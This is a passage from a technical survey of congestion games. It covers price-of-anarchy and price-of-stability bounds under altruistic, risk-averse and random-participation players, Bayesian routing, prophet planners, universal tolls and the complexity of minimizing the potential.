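When ρ is below σ, the proof needs one more check. For σ = 1, Kleer and Schäfer proved that very large loads put the strictest condition on ρ. For other values of σ, resources with y = 2 might put a stricter one. They compared the two conditions numerically for σ between 1/2 and 2, in steps of one millionth, and found that large loads always gave the stricter condition. They have no general proof of this, but for any single value of σ, a short calculation settles the comparison and completes the proof. At σ = 1/2, large loads require ρ ≥ 0.447, while y = 2 requires at most ρ ≥ 0.432,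 so the formula holds for ρ down to 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

No smaller weight does better. When σ = 1/2, the ratio in the large circular game approaches 1.618 for every positive ρ if each h resource has 2.618 users in the long outcome for each user in the short one. For a randomly ordered queue, the price of anarchy is therefore lowest when players are slightly optimistic and act as if 45 percent of the other users were ahead of them, instead of half. The improvement is small, from 1.667 with risk-neutral players to 1.618.

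Kleer and Schäfer left open the exact price of anarchy for σ = 1 and ρ below 0.626. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) gives an upper bound for sufficiently spiteful players, which settles the remaining range for σ = 1. For σ = 1/2 and ρ below 1/√5, there appears to be no published formula, although Chandan and colleagues' linear program can compute the value for any given number of players.

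### The best equilibrium

The game with perceived costs has a potential of its own,

Φ_ρ(s) = Σ { a_e[x_e + ρx_e(x_e − 1)/2] + b_e·x_e }, summed over all resources e.

An outcome s with the lowest Φ_ρ is an equilibrium, so no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum s*. The potential of s is also at most that of s*. Kleer and Schäfer bounded the price of stability by adding suitable multiples of the two resulting inequalities.

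In the ordinary game, give the first inequality weight 1 and the second weight δ. We want to show that, on every resource,

(y² + y − x² − x)/2 + δ[y(x + 1) − x²] ≤ (1 + δ)y² − x².

The first term on the left is the difference in potential, and the second is δ times what the players would lose by switching. Summed over all resources, the left side is at least zero, so C(s) ≤ (1 + δ)C(s*). The right side minus the left contains the quadratic terms

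(1/2 + δ)y² − δxy − (1/2 − δ)x².

For large loads, these terms determine the sign, and they are never negative if 1 − 3δ² ≤ 0. The smallest possible δ is therefore 1/√3, which gives a bound of 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577. At this δ, the quadratic terms form a perfect square that is zero when x is 3.73 times y. Kleer and Schäfer checked that the inequality still holds for whole numbers when the remaining terms are included.

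For general weights, write R for √(σ(σ + 2)). The same method gives a price of stability of

(R + σ)/(R + ρ − σ), if 2σ/(1 + σ + R) ≤ ρ ≤ 2σ.

Below the lower limit, the proof would have to multiply the potential inequality by a negative weight, which would reverse it. At the upper limit, ρ = 2σ, the potential Φ_ρ equals the social cost, so the price of stability is 1, as it was for worst-case players in random order. Players who care only about the social cost also have an optimal equilibrium.

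| Players | σ | ρ | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs, best fixed toll | 1 | 0.626 | 2.155 | 2.013 |
| Ordinary costs, selfish | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| Ordinary costs, fully altruistic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Random order, slightly optimistic | 1/2 | 0.447 | 1.618 | 1.519 |
| Random order, risk-neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.667 | 1.447 |
| Random order, worst-case | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

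For a given σ, a larger ρ improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium but weakens it for the worst. A planner who can steer players towards a good equilibrium therefore has reason to make them more cautious or altruistic, while a planner who cannot would prefer a lower ρ.

Kleer and Schäfer proved that these values are exact using the game that gives 1.447 for risk-neutral players. In this game, some players have a choice and others can use only the crowded resource. Each pair of players with a choice also shares some smaller resources. As more players join the crowded resource, these smaller resources raise the alternative's cost at the same rate, so the alternative never becomes attractive. For the ordinary game, the group without a choice is 0.366 times as large as the group with one.

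The same bound applies to approximate equilibria. For ρ ≥ 1, perceived costs lie between the true cost and ρ times the true cost, so every equilibrium of the perceived game is a ρ-approximate equilibrium of the ordinary game. The ordinary game therefore always has a 1.1-approximate equilibrium with a social cost of at most 1.49 times the optimum, and the optimum itself is a 2-approximate equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues had obtained this bound earlier by a different method.

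### Negative constant terms

All the bounds so far require b ≥ 0, but a cost function can have a negative constant term and still be positive at every load of 1 or more. In the 2026 paper, Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs one second for the first task and two seconds for each later task, because it has to cool down between tasks. Its cost function is 2x − 1.

If every resource has the same affine cost function, we can choose units in which a single user pays 1. The cost is then 1 + ρ(x − 1), with constant term 1 − ρ, and the planner counts the same costs, so σ = ρ. The formula for the price of anarchy becomes

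2ρ + 1/(ρ + 1).

The price of anarchy is 2.5 at ρ = 1, where the constant term is zero. It is 4.33 for the machine, where ρ is 2, and 20.1 for the cost 10x − 9, and it grows without bound as ρ increases. With a non-negative constant term, doubling the load can at most double the cost, but without that restriction a second user can multiply a resource's cost by any factor. The price of stability is 1 + √(ρ/(ρ + 2)) for ρ ≥ 1/4. This is always below 2, so some equilibrium costs less than twice the optimum.

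If resources may have different cost functions, two players are enough for an unbounded ratio. In a game from the 2026 paper, each player chooses A or B. There are four resources, one for each combination of choices, and a player uses the two that match their own choice. The players therefore always share exactly one resource, and each has one other to themselves. Suppose any resource costs 0.1 for a single user, and the costs for two users are such that each player's total is as follows:

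| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 101 | 100 |
| First player chooses B | 1 | 101 |

If the first player chooses B and the second chooses A, each has a cost of 1. The opposite choices are also an equilibrium, because each player has a cost of 100 and switching would raise it to 101. The ratio between the two total costs is 100, and we can make it as large as we like by replacing 100 and 101 with larger numbers.

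A second game has two identical servers, where each player's cost is ε² when alone on a server and ε when sharing it, with ε < 1/2. If both players choose a server at random, they collide half the time, and neither can do better by always choosing the same one. Their expected total cost is (1 + ε)/(2ε) times the optimum, or 50.5 times at ε = 0.01. The ratio is large because sharing a server multiplies each player's cost by 1/ε. Piliouras and colleagues stress that this happens even though the second user raises the cost by less than ε, but the size of that increase depends on the units of cost.

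Players who learn gradually usually avoid these bad equilibria. If they start the A-or-B game from randomly chosen probabilities, at most 1 in 101 starting points leads to the bad equilibrium. The average cost is less than twice the optimum, however large the ratio between the costs of the two equilibria.

Even this average has no limit if we may subtract a constant from all costs. Subtracting 0.99 from every total in the table leaves the players' choices unchanged, but the good equilibrium now costs each player 0.01 and the bad one 99.01, a ratio of 9,901. Piliouras and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy depends on how the costs are written as well as on how players behave. This is a serious problem when the costs come from a curve fitted to data and their zero point is arbitrary. It matters less when costs are measured in minutes, because a fixed travel time is part of every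 trip and belongs in the comparison.

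## Not knowing who else will take part: random participation and private information

Commuters may know the roads but not who else will travel today, or how much traffic each will bring. Economists model such situations as Bayesian games. Each player has a type, which only that player knows, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type they might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player of any type can lower their expected cost by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs.

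### Traffic that only its owner knows

*Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information* (Gairing, Monien and Tiemann, 2006) applies this idea to routing. Each of n users sends traffic over one of m parallel links, and a user's type is the amount they send. The delay on a link is its total traffic divided by its capacity.

A user's best link may depend on how much traffic the user has to send. Suppose one link has capacity 1 and another has capacity 5, and a user with 10 units of traffic is on the faster link. A second user has either 1 unit or 5 units, with equal probability. One unit would have a delay of 1 on the slow link and 11/5 = 2.2 on the fast one, while five units would have delays of 5 and 3. In the only equilibrium, the second user therefore uses the slow link when it has 1 unit and the fast link when it has 5.

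Gairing and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium always exists, even when strategies are sets of resources, as long as costs are affine. The proof treats each type of each user as a separate player. Take a type that occurs with probability π and has traffic w. On a resource with cost c(x) = ax + b, let δ be the traffic this type expects from the other users. For each resource it uses, the type contributes

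πw[c(δ + w) + c(w)]

to the potential. When the type joins a resource, the potential gains this amount. The other users of the resource now expect more traffic, which raises their contributions by πw·aδ in total. The two increases add up to

πw[c(δ + w) + c(w) + aδ] = 2πw·c(δ + w).

Leaving a resource lowers the potential in the same way. A move therefore changes the potential by 2πw times the change in the type's expected cost, so an outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. The types need not be independent, because the probability that two types meet does not depend on which of them is moving.

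Independence does help in finding an equilibrium. If the links are identical and the types are independent, one can find an equilibrium by taking users in decreasing order of expected traffic and placing each on the link with the least expected traffic so far. If types are correlated, a user can learn something about the others' traffic from their own, so this method can fail.

For n users and m identical links, Gairing and colleagues showed that the sum of users' expected delays in equilibrium is at most (m + n − 1)/m times its minimum, even if users randomize. This ratio can be large even without private information. Suppose there are two links, one user sends a file that occupies a link for a minute, and ten users send messages of negligible size. If everyone chooses a link at random, nobody gains by changing. The file takes a minute and each message waits half a minute on average, so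 the delays add up to 6 minutes. If all the messages used the other link, the total would be 1 minute.

The ratio of 6 is far above the value of 2.618 for affine games with players of different sizes. That value applies when each player's delay is weighted by their traffic, in which case messages would hardly count. Here the delay of a message counts as much as the delay of a file.

Private information does matter when the planner judges outcomes by the highest expected delay of any user. With m links and n users, the bound is 2 − 1/m when all traffic is known and (m + n − 1)/m when it is private. Suppose eleven users share two links, and each has a 100-minute file on one day in 100 and a negligible message on all other days. If all files use one link and all messages the other, each user's expected delay is 1.1 minutes. If each user picks a link at random, it is 6 minutes, about 5.5 times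 as long. With known traffic, the ratio could not exceed 1.5.

### When smoothness bounds survive private information

In the smoothness proof, each player considers switching to their strategy in the optimum. If the optimum depends on everyone's types, a player cannot work out that strategy. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) and *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) independently give conditions under which the bounds still hold.

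Player i does not know the other players' types, but can draw imaginary types for them from the known probabilities and play the strategy that the optimum would give i if those types were real. In equilibrium, this change of strategy cannot lower i's expected cost. If types are independent, the imaginary types together with i's own type are distributed like a fresh draw of everyone's types, and they are independent of the others' actual actions.

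Let x_e be the load on resource e in equilibrium and y_e the load in the optimum for a separate, fresh draw of types. Adding up over all players, the expected social cost in equilibrium is at most the average of

Σ y_e[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e].

The inequality behind the 5/2 bound holds for every pair of whole-number loads, so it also holds on average. The expected social cost of an equilibrium is therefore at most 5/2 times that of the optimum, even though the optimum can depend on everyone's actual types.

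This argument applies the smoothness inequality to two outcomes from different draws of types, so the inequality has to hold across types, as it does for affine congestion games. The assumption that types are independent is more restrictive. A driver who travels only on the day of a football match can infer that many other people are travelling too, and would underestimate the traffic by relying on the usual frequencies of their types. Roughgarden showed that smoothness bounds do not always extend to games with correlated types.

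*Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) extends the bounds to a class of equilibria in which players report their types to a mediator and gain nothing by lying or disobeying.

*Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* also describes a learning process that computes such an equilibrium efficiently.

### Players who may stay at home

A bound that holds for every distribution of types gives little information about any particular one. In *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019) studied how the price of anarchy depends on players' probabilities of taking part. Each player i takes part with a known probability p_i, independently of the others, and incurs no cost otherwise. Players choose their strategies before they know who will take part. The probabilities describe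 a given kind of day, since bad weather may keep many people at home at once, which would violate independence.

These games have a potential function whatever the cost functions are. Each possible set of participants plays an ordinary congestion game with its own Rosenthal potential. When a player changes strategy, the average of these potentials, weighted by the probability of each set, changes by exactly the same amount as the player's expected cost, so a pure equilibrium exists.

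Now suppose that everyone takes part with the same probability p, and that x players have chosen a resource with cost function ax + b. A player who takes part expects to meet p(x − 1) of the others there, and so expects to pay

a[1 + p(x − 1)] + b.

This is the perceived cost in Kleer and Schäfer's model with ρ = p. The expected total cost on the resource is px times this perceived cost. The factor p is the same for every resource, so it cancels in any ratio, and the planner's weight σ is also p.

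Let p be the largest participation probability in the game. For affine costs, Cominetti and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is

- 4/3 if 0 < p ≤ 1/4;
- [1 + p + √(p(2 + p))]/[1 − p + √(p(2 + p))] if 1/4 ≤ p ≤ 0.377;
- 2p + 1/(1 + p) if p ≥ 0.377.

The boundary 0.377 is the real solution of 8p³ + 4p² = 1. The third expression is Kleer and Schäfer's formula with ρ = σ = p. They had proved it for p ≥ 1/2, and their formula for the best equilibrium, 1 + √(p/(2 + p)), holds for p ≥ 1/4.

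| Largest participation probability | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.58 |

At p = 1/2, the values are the same as for risk-neutral players whom a server handles in random order. With affine costs, a player's expected cost depends only on the average number of other users ahead of them in the random queue, or present in this game, and in both cases that average is half of the other users.

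The two games differ for other costs, because the number of players ahead in a random queue varies more than the number of other players who take part under random participation. With three users and a cost equal to the square of the load, a player's expected cost in the random queue is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.67. With random participation, a player who takes part meets zero, one or two others with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the expected cost is 4.5.

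### What sets the value in each range

When the participation probability p is high, the three-player game is again the worst case, but its cost functions have to change. If every cost equals the load, a player on the long strategy has an expected cost of 3 + 2p, and switching to the short one would change it to 2 + 3p. The second cost is lower whenever p is below 1, so the bad equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that a player doesn't take part. Meir, Tennenholtz and colleagues had already studied this effect in 2012.

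Setting the cost of each h resource to p times its load restores the tie. The resulting game attains Kleer and Schäfer's bound with ρ = σ = p.

For p ≤ 1/4, the smoothness inequality holds with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, the values for nonatomic games. Let x players use a resource in equilibrium and y in the optimum. After rearrangement, the inequality requires

p(2y − x − 1)² + x(1 − 3p) − p ≥ 0.

For x = 0 and y ≥ 1, the left side is p[(2y − 1)² − 1], which is never negative. For x ≥ 1, it is at least 1 − 4p, which is non-negative when p ≤ 1/4. When p > 1/4, the inequality fails on resources that have one player in each outcome, and the bound begins to rise.

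Pigou's roads show that 4/3 is the right value even when people rarely travel. Suppose each of 2,000 commuters travels one day in ten. One road takes x minutes when x commuters use it, and the other always takes 201 minutes. Even if everyone chooses the first road, a commuter who travels expects the trip to take only 1 + 1,999/10 = 200.9 minutes, so nobody chooses the second. If half chose each road, the average trip would take about 151 minutes.

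If the number of players stays fixed while p falls towards zero, players rarely share a resource and the ratio tends to 1. A ratio of 4/3 requires enough players to keep the resources busy.

For p between 1/4 and 0.377, the worst case is a large circular game like the one that limits the benefit of tolls. At p = 0.3, each shared resource has about 2.13 times as many users in the bad equilibrium as in the optimum.

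The expected number of participants is a poor guide to inefficiency. Three players who always take part can have a ratio of 5/2, while for six players who each take part half the time, it is at most 5/3. Random participation can also raise the ratio, as in a game with two roads, one that takes x minutes when x drivers use it and one that always takes 2.5. Two drivers who always travel both choose the first road, and the ratio is 4/3.5 = 8/7. Four drivers who each travel half the time can also all choose the first road in equilibrium, but the ratio is then 5/4.

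### Why equal probabilities are the worst case

Suppose the highest participation probability in a game is 1/2, and one player takes part with probability 1/5. We can replace that player's single draw with two. The player stays in after the first draw with probability 2/5 and, if still in, takes part with probability 1/2. If we split every player's draw this way, all players left after the first draw take part with the same probability, 1/2.

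The smoothness inequality for equal probabilities applies to any set of players left after the first draw. Averaging over the first draw preserves this inequality, so any smoothness bound for equal probabilities also covers the original game. Cominetti and colleagues used the fact that, for equal probabilities, the best smoothness bound equals the worst-case price of anarchy. No game with unequal probabilities can therefore exceed that worst case, and the price of anarchy cannot fall as the highest probability rises.

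A similar averaging argument explains a 2019 result by Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder. If the optimum assigns each player one strategy in advance, the ordinary smoothness inequality holds for every set of participants. The 5/2 bound therefore holds even if participation is correlated, and the argument does not require players to guess who else is present.

### A planner who sees who turns up

So far in this model, the planner has also had to choose everyone's strategy before knowing who takes part. Cominetti and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison, because players and planner face similar uncertainty. They left open how much worse the ratio becomes against a "prophet" planner, who assigns strategies after seeing who takes part. Their later paper, *Ordinary and prophet planning under uncertainty in Bernoulli congestion games* (2025), covers both planners.

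An example shows how much the prophet's information can reduce costs. Suppose each of 100,000 people has a job with probability 1/100 and can send it to any of 1,000 identical servers. A job's cost is the number of jobs on its server. In equilibrium, 100 people choose each server, and someone with a job has an expected cost of 1 + 99/100 = 1.99. An ordinary planner could do no better. A prophet would see about 1,000 jobs and put roughly one on each server, for an average cost of about 1.03.

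The ratio is 1.94 against the prophet and 1 against the ordinary planner, so the entire loss comes from choosing before knowing which jobs will take part, and none of it from selfishness. With more servers and rarer jobs, the ratio against the prophet approaches 2.

Roughgarden's argument gives a bound of 5/2 against the prophet for every p, and we can sharpen it for a given p. Suppose all players have the same probability p and 1/p is a whole number. If x players choose a resource in equilibrium and the prophet puts y participants on it, then

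y(1 + px) ≤ [(4 + p)/3]y² + (1/3)px(1 − p + px).

For y = 0, this is clear. For y = 1, the right side minus the left is (px − 1)(px − 1 − p)/3. It is never negative, because px moves in steps of p and so cannot lie strictly between 1 and 1 + p. For y ≥ 2, the difference is a quadratic in px with negative discriminant. The price of anarchy against the prophet is therefore at most

[(4 + p)/3]/(2/3) = 2 + p/2.

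At p = 1, the bound is the usual 5/2, and the two planners are the same because every player takes part. At p = 1/2, the bound is 2.25, compared with 5/3 for the ordinary planner. As p tends to 0, the bound tends to 2, the value approached in the server example, compared with 4/3 for the ordinary planner.

The choice of planner depends on the purpose. Comparing the equilibrium with the ordinary planner isolates the harm from selfish choices. A company that can dispatch jobs as they arrive is closer to the prophet, so the larger ratio better estimates what it could gain by assigning the jobs itself.

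### Large populations and random demand

When many players each take part with a small probability, the load on a resource approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2023) proved in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* that such games approach a nonatomic game with adjusted costs, and that their price of anarchy approaches that of the nonatomic game.

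With affine costs, a player on a resource with average load x expects x others and adds one unit, so the expected cost is a(x + 1) + b. This is again affine, which explains the value of 4/3. The player's own unit adds a constant term, a, so the equilibrium may be inefficient even if b = 0, whereas in an ordinary nonatomic game with costs proportional to load, the equilibrium is optimal.

In other models, the total amount of traffic is random even though each driver is negligible. Wang, Doan and Chen studied the price of anarchy under such demand in 2014. Suppose 50 cars travel on half of all days and 150 on the other half. The average day has 100 cars, but most trips take place on busy days, so a driver shares the roads with 125 cars on average. If a share z of the drivers always takes a road whose travel time in minutes equals its load, a driver on that road expects to spend 125z minutes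 on it.

Drivers who use this figure play an ordinary nonatomic game. With affine costs, the price of anarchy is still at most 4/3 relative to a planner who must also fix the shares in advance. If drivers think only of the average day, they expect 100z minutes and underestimate congestion by a fifth, which raises the bound to 1.56. Pigou's two-road network attains this bound.

### Cautious players and uncertain participation

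Cominetti and colleagues model players as risk-neutral. Angelidakis and colleagues combine random participation with risk aversion in their game on parallel roads, where players want to be sure of arriving within a certain time.

When players plan for the worst case and p is at least 1/2, Kleer and Schäfer's formula gives the exact price of anarchy. Each player assumes that everyone will turn up, so ρ is 1, while the planner's weight σ is still p. The price of anarchy is therefore p + 3/2. At p = 3/4 it is 2.25, compared with 2.07 for risk-neutral players. At p = 1/2, the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1, the same as in a randomly ordered queue.

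At low probabilities, assuming that everyone will turn up is far more harmful. On busy roads, it amounts to overestimating the traffic by a factor of 1/p. On Pigou's roads, the ratio can then reach 2.78 at p = 1/10, as found earlier for a tenfold overestimate, and about 25 at p = 1/100. For risk-neutral players, it stays at 4/3.

The same formula covers milder caution in special cases. Suppose each player chooses a single resource whose cost is its load plus a constant, and minimizes the mean plus γ times the variance of that cost. The number of others present has mean p(x − 1) and variance p(1 − p)(x − 1), so the player acts as if ρ were p[1 + γ(1 − p)]. With p = 1/2 and γ = 1, ρ is 3/4 and the price of anarchy is at most 1.86. If a strategy contains several resources, the variance of its total cost is no longer the sum of the resources' variances, because one player's absence may lower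 the load on more than one of them. There appears to be no published formula for that case.

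## Changing perceived costs to lower the potential, 2020 to 2026

In the models so far, risk attitudes, biases or altruism determined the costs that players perceive. A designer can sometimes choose these costs instead, by charging tolls or by setting the costs that simulated players in an algorithm respond to. With Kleer and Schäfer's weight ρ, the designer sets a single number. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi allowed a separate perceived cost for every load, and looked for the costs that keep the potential lowest at equilibrium.

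Changing the perceived costs can improve the block algorithm, whose approximation factor is essentially the stretch. For affine costs, the change lowers this factor from 2 to 1.61.

### A separate cost for every load

Suppose a resource has true cost c(x), but players respond to a modified cost c′(x). Let h(x) be the resource's contribution to the designer's objective at load x. If the objective is the potential, then h(x) = c(1) + ... + c(x).

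Let s be an equilibrium under the modified costs, with loads x, and let s* be the outcome with the lowest objective, with loads y. No player gains by switching to their strategy in s*, so

Σ [y·c′(x + 1) − x·c′(x)] ≥ 0, summed over all resources.

By the same steps as in the stretch proof, the objective at s is at most λ times its minimum if every resource satisfies, for all whole numbers x and y,

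λ·h(y) ≥ y·c′(x + 1) − x·c′(x) + h(x).

The designer can choose c′(1), c′(2) and so on, and the condition is linear in these numbers and in λ. A linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, therefore finds the best modified costs quickly. The designer can solve it for each cost function separately, without knowing the rest of the game.

For y ≥ 1, the constraints give an upper bound on c′(x + 1) in terms of c′(x). For y = 0, they require x·c′(x) to be at least h(x), which gives a lower bound on c′(x). A value of λ works if the upper bounds never fall below the lower bounds.

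### Why the bound must hold for every subset of players

The block algorithm applies the stretch bound to a subset of the players, but modified costs that work well for the whole game may work badly for some of its players.

If t players with fixed strategies use a resource, the first of the others to join it has the true cost c(t + 1) and responds to c′(t + 1). Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi therefore required, for every t,

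λ[c(t + 1) + ... + c(t + y)] ≥ y·c′(t + x + 1) − x·c′(t + x) + c(t + 1) + ... + c(t + x).

Setting x = 1 and y = 0 shows that a modified cost is never lower than the true cost, and setting x = 0 and y = 1 shows that it is at most λ times the true cost.

For c(x) = x, a short calculation shows where 1.61 comes from. Taking t = 0, with y = 1 for the first three loads and y = 2 for the fourth, gives

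- c′(1) ≤ λ;
- c′(2) ≤ λ + c′(1) − 1 ≤ 2λ − 1;
- c′(3) ≤ λ + 2c′(2) − 3 ≤ 5λ − 5;
- c′(4) ≤ [3λ + 3c′(3) − 6]/2 ≤ 9λ − 10.5.

Since c′(4) must be at least 4, λ is at least 14.5/9, or about 1.611. The linear program shows that higher loads do not require a larger λ.

At this λ, the modified costs for loads 1 to 4 are 1.61, 2.22, 3.06 and 4. They penalize strategies that use many lightly loaded resources, as a fixed toll does. In the three-player game with all costs equal to the load, a player in the bad outcome perceives a cost of 1.61 + 2 × 2.22 = 6.06 and can reduce it to 2.22 + 3.06 = 5.28 by switching, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again if each h resource costs 0.44 times its load, but its potential is then only 1.61 times the minimum.

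In each phase of the improved algorithm, the players who are about to freeze still respond to true costs, and those in the next block respond to modified costs c′. With two sets of costs in use, Rosenthal's potential no longer falls with every move. The potential built from c′ still falls with every move, because modified costs lie between the true costs and λ times the true costs, so a player who cuts their true cost by more than a factor of λ also cuts their modified cost. The number of moves stays polynomial, and the final outcome is an approximate equilibrium under the true costs.

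| Degree of the cost polynomials | Factor with true costs | Factor with modified costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

Nobody knows how close these factors are to the best possible for approximate equilibria. Skopalik and Vöcking's hardness proof uses unnaturally steep cost functions, and little is known about lower bounds for linear or polynomial costs.

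### Tolls that lower the social cost

The same linear program can be used to compute tolls when the objective is the social cost, with h(x) = x·c(x). The toll at load x is c′(x) − c(x), and the planner refunds it. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi call such tolls universal because each depends only on its resource's cost function and load. The tolls remain valid when players or resources join or leave the game. Paccagnan and colleagues found the same method independently.

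For linear costs, these tolls lower the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012. They cannot lower it to 2 because, at λ = 2 and c(x) = x, c′ must be at most 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6.5 and 5 for loads 1 to 7, respectively, but at least 7 for load 7.

No other universal toll does better, and an example with 16 identical servers shows why. In one equilibrium, six servers are empty, six have one job, three have two and one has three. Each of the 15 jobs can use only one other server, which has one job fewer than its present server, and no two jobs share an alternative. A job that moved would therefore face the same load as before. Any toll that depends only on the cost function and the load would also be the same, so no job would gain by moving.

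If all 15 jobs moved, each would have a server to itself. When each job's cost is the load on its server, the total cost would fall from 6 + 3 × 4 + 9 = 27 to 15, a ratio of 1.8. In larger versions the ratio approaches 2, or 2.012 if some servers have several jobs in the optimum.

A planner who knows which jobs can use which servers could break these ties by charging different tolls on identical servers. Caragiannis and colleagues had designed tolls for linear costs that use such information about the whole game, and Bilò and Vinci had done the same for polynomial costs. With linear costs, these tolls reduce the price of anarchy to 2. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, proved that no tolls computable in polynomial time can guarantee a lower price of anarchy than these designs, unless P = NP. The same limit applies to polynomial-time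 algorithms that assign every player a strategy directly.

| Degree | No toll | Best fixed toll | Best universal toll | Toll for the whole game | Toll equal to the delay caused to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 15 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 267.6 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 52 | 391 |
| 5 | 1,514 | 470 | 220 | 203 | 2,124 |

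The universal values in the table are from Paccagnan and colleagues. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi list higher values for degrees four and five, 65.12 and 641.32, so those are not optimal. Knowing the whole game improves the guarantee by less than 10 percent at every degree in the table.

Paccagnan and Gairing's limit has a simple form. For a cost function c, it is the largest value, over whole numbers y ≥ 1, of

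(average of P·c(P)) / (y·c(y)),

where P is a random load that follows a Poisson distribution with mean y. The server example shows where such a distribution can come from. In its larger versions, the number of jobs per server in the bad equilibrium follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, while the optimum has one job on nearly every server. The average of P² is then 2, which is the limit for linear costs.

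For the cost ax + b, the limit is 1 + a/(a + b). If a road takes 9 minutes plus one minute per car, the limit is 1.1. Paccagnan and Gairing also examined a formula that traffic engineers often use, in which travel time is a constant plus a multiple of the fourth power of the load. In commonly used test networks, the constant is much larger than the multiple, and the limit is close to 1.

### Computing the lowest potential

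An algorithm could also look for the outcome with the lowest potential directly. Bilò and colleagues determined when this is possible in polynomial time for costs that do not fall with load. The answer depends on how many resources a strategy can contain and on whether all players have the same strategies:

| | One resource | Up to two | Up to three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategies for everyone | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
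| Different strategies | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the polynomial cases, the problem amounts to matching players with places. The algorithm treats each resource as a row of places, where the k-th place costs c(k). If every player needs one resource, it minimizes the total cost of assigning each player to a place on a resource they can use. Later places never cost less than earlier ones, so the cheapest assignment can fill each row from the front, and its total cost is then the potential.

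If each player needs two resources and all have the same options, each player corresponds to a link between two places. The algorithm then chooses one link per player, with no two links sharing a place, which is again a standard matching problem. If the players' options differ, each choice must combine a player and two places. Matching triples is hard in general, which may explain why the problem becomes NP-hard in this case.

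The hardness results hold even for linear costs. If costs may be arbitrarily steep, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed approximation factor in the hard cases, unless P = NP. But in a road network where all players share an origin and destination, an older method by Fabrikant and colleagues finds the minimum potential quickly, however many roads a route contains.

When costs fall with load, as when users split a fixed price, the difficulty of minimizing the potential depends on whether all players have the same strategies. If they do, some outcome of lowest potential puts everyone on the same strategy, so an algorithm can find it by trying each strategy in turn. If they don't, the problem is NP-hard even when each player chooses between two single resources. For single-resource strategies, the best polynomial-time approximation factor for n players is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n,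 or about 5.2 for 100 players.

To approximate the potential in the hard cases with non-decreasing costs, Bilò and colleagues turned it into a social cost. They replaced each cost function with its average over all places,

c̄(x) = [c(1) + ... + c(x)]/x.

With x players, the total cost on the resource becomes x·c̄(x), which is the resource's contribution to the original potential. Paccagnan and Gairing's algorithm for minimizing social cost and their hardness result then both apply.

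For polynomial costs, the worst case is a mean load of 1, so the best possible factor for costs of degree d is the average of 1^d + 2^d + ... + P^d, where P follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This formula gives the factors stated earlier. For linear costs, the average of P(P + 1)/2 is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The factor is 17/6 for degree two, which Bilò and colleagues round up to 2.84, and 6.75 for degree three.

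These factors also limit what modified costs can achieve. Local search quickly finds an outcome that is nearly an equilibrium under the modified costs, and its potential is at most about λ times the minimum. For linear costs, λ therefore cannot be below 1.5 unless P = NP, so the value of 1.61 can't be lowered much. The gap is wider at degree five, where λ is 98.14 and the lower limit is 65.92.

### Consequences for players served in random order

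When a resource serves its users in random order, the potential is the total cost that players actually incur. The results above therefore imply consequences for such queues, though the papers do not state them.

The averaged cost c̄(x) is a risk-neutral player's expected cost in a random queue, so the game that Bilò and colleagues construct as a mathematical device is the random-order game itself. For affine costs, tolls designed for the whole game lower its price of anarchy from 5/3 to 1.5. No polynomial-time algorithm for assigning players to strategies can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. If each job needs only one server, however, the matching method finds the exact optimum.

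Universal modified costs can do better here than in the block algorithm, because all players respond to them at once and the condition for subsets is unnecessary. For linear costs, the lower bound on c′(x) drops from x to (x + 1)/2, and solving the linear program with this bound gives λ = 1.533.

No universal toll can improve on this value. In the example with 16 servers, random service reduces the bad equilibrium's total from 27 to 6 + 3 × 3 + 6 = 21, while the optimum remains 15, so the ratio is 1.4. In larger versions with a suitable mix of loads, the ratio approaches 1.533.

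| What players respond to | Price of anarchy, random order, affine costs |
|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 2 |
| Expected cost | 1.667 |
| Best fixed weight on other users, 1/√5 | 1.618 |
| Best universal cost for each load | 1.533 |
| Expected cost plus tolls for the whole game | 1.5 |

For loads up to eight, the best universal costs make players act as if between 35 and 40 percent of the other users were ahead of them, instead of half. Better-chosen perceptions thus remove only about a fifth of the excess above 1 with risk-neutral players, but almost half of the excess with pessimistic players.

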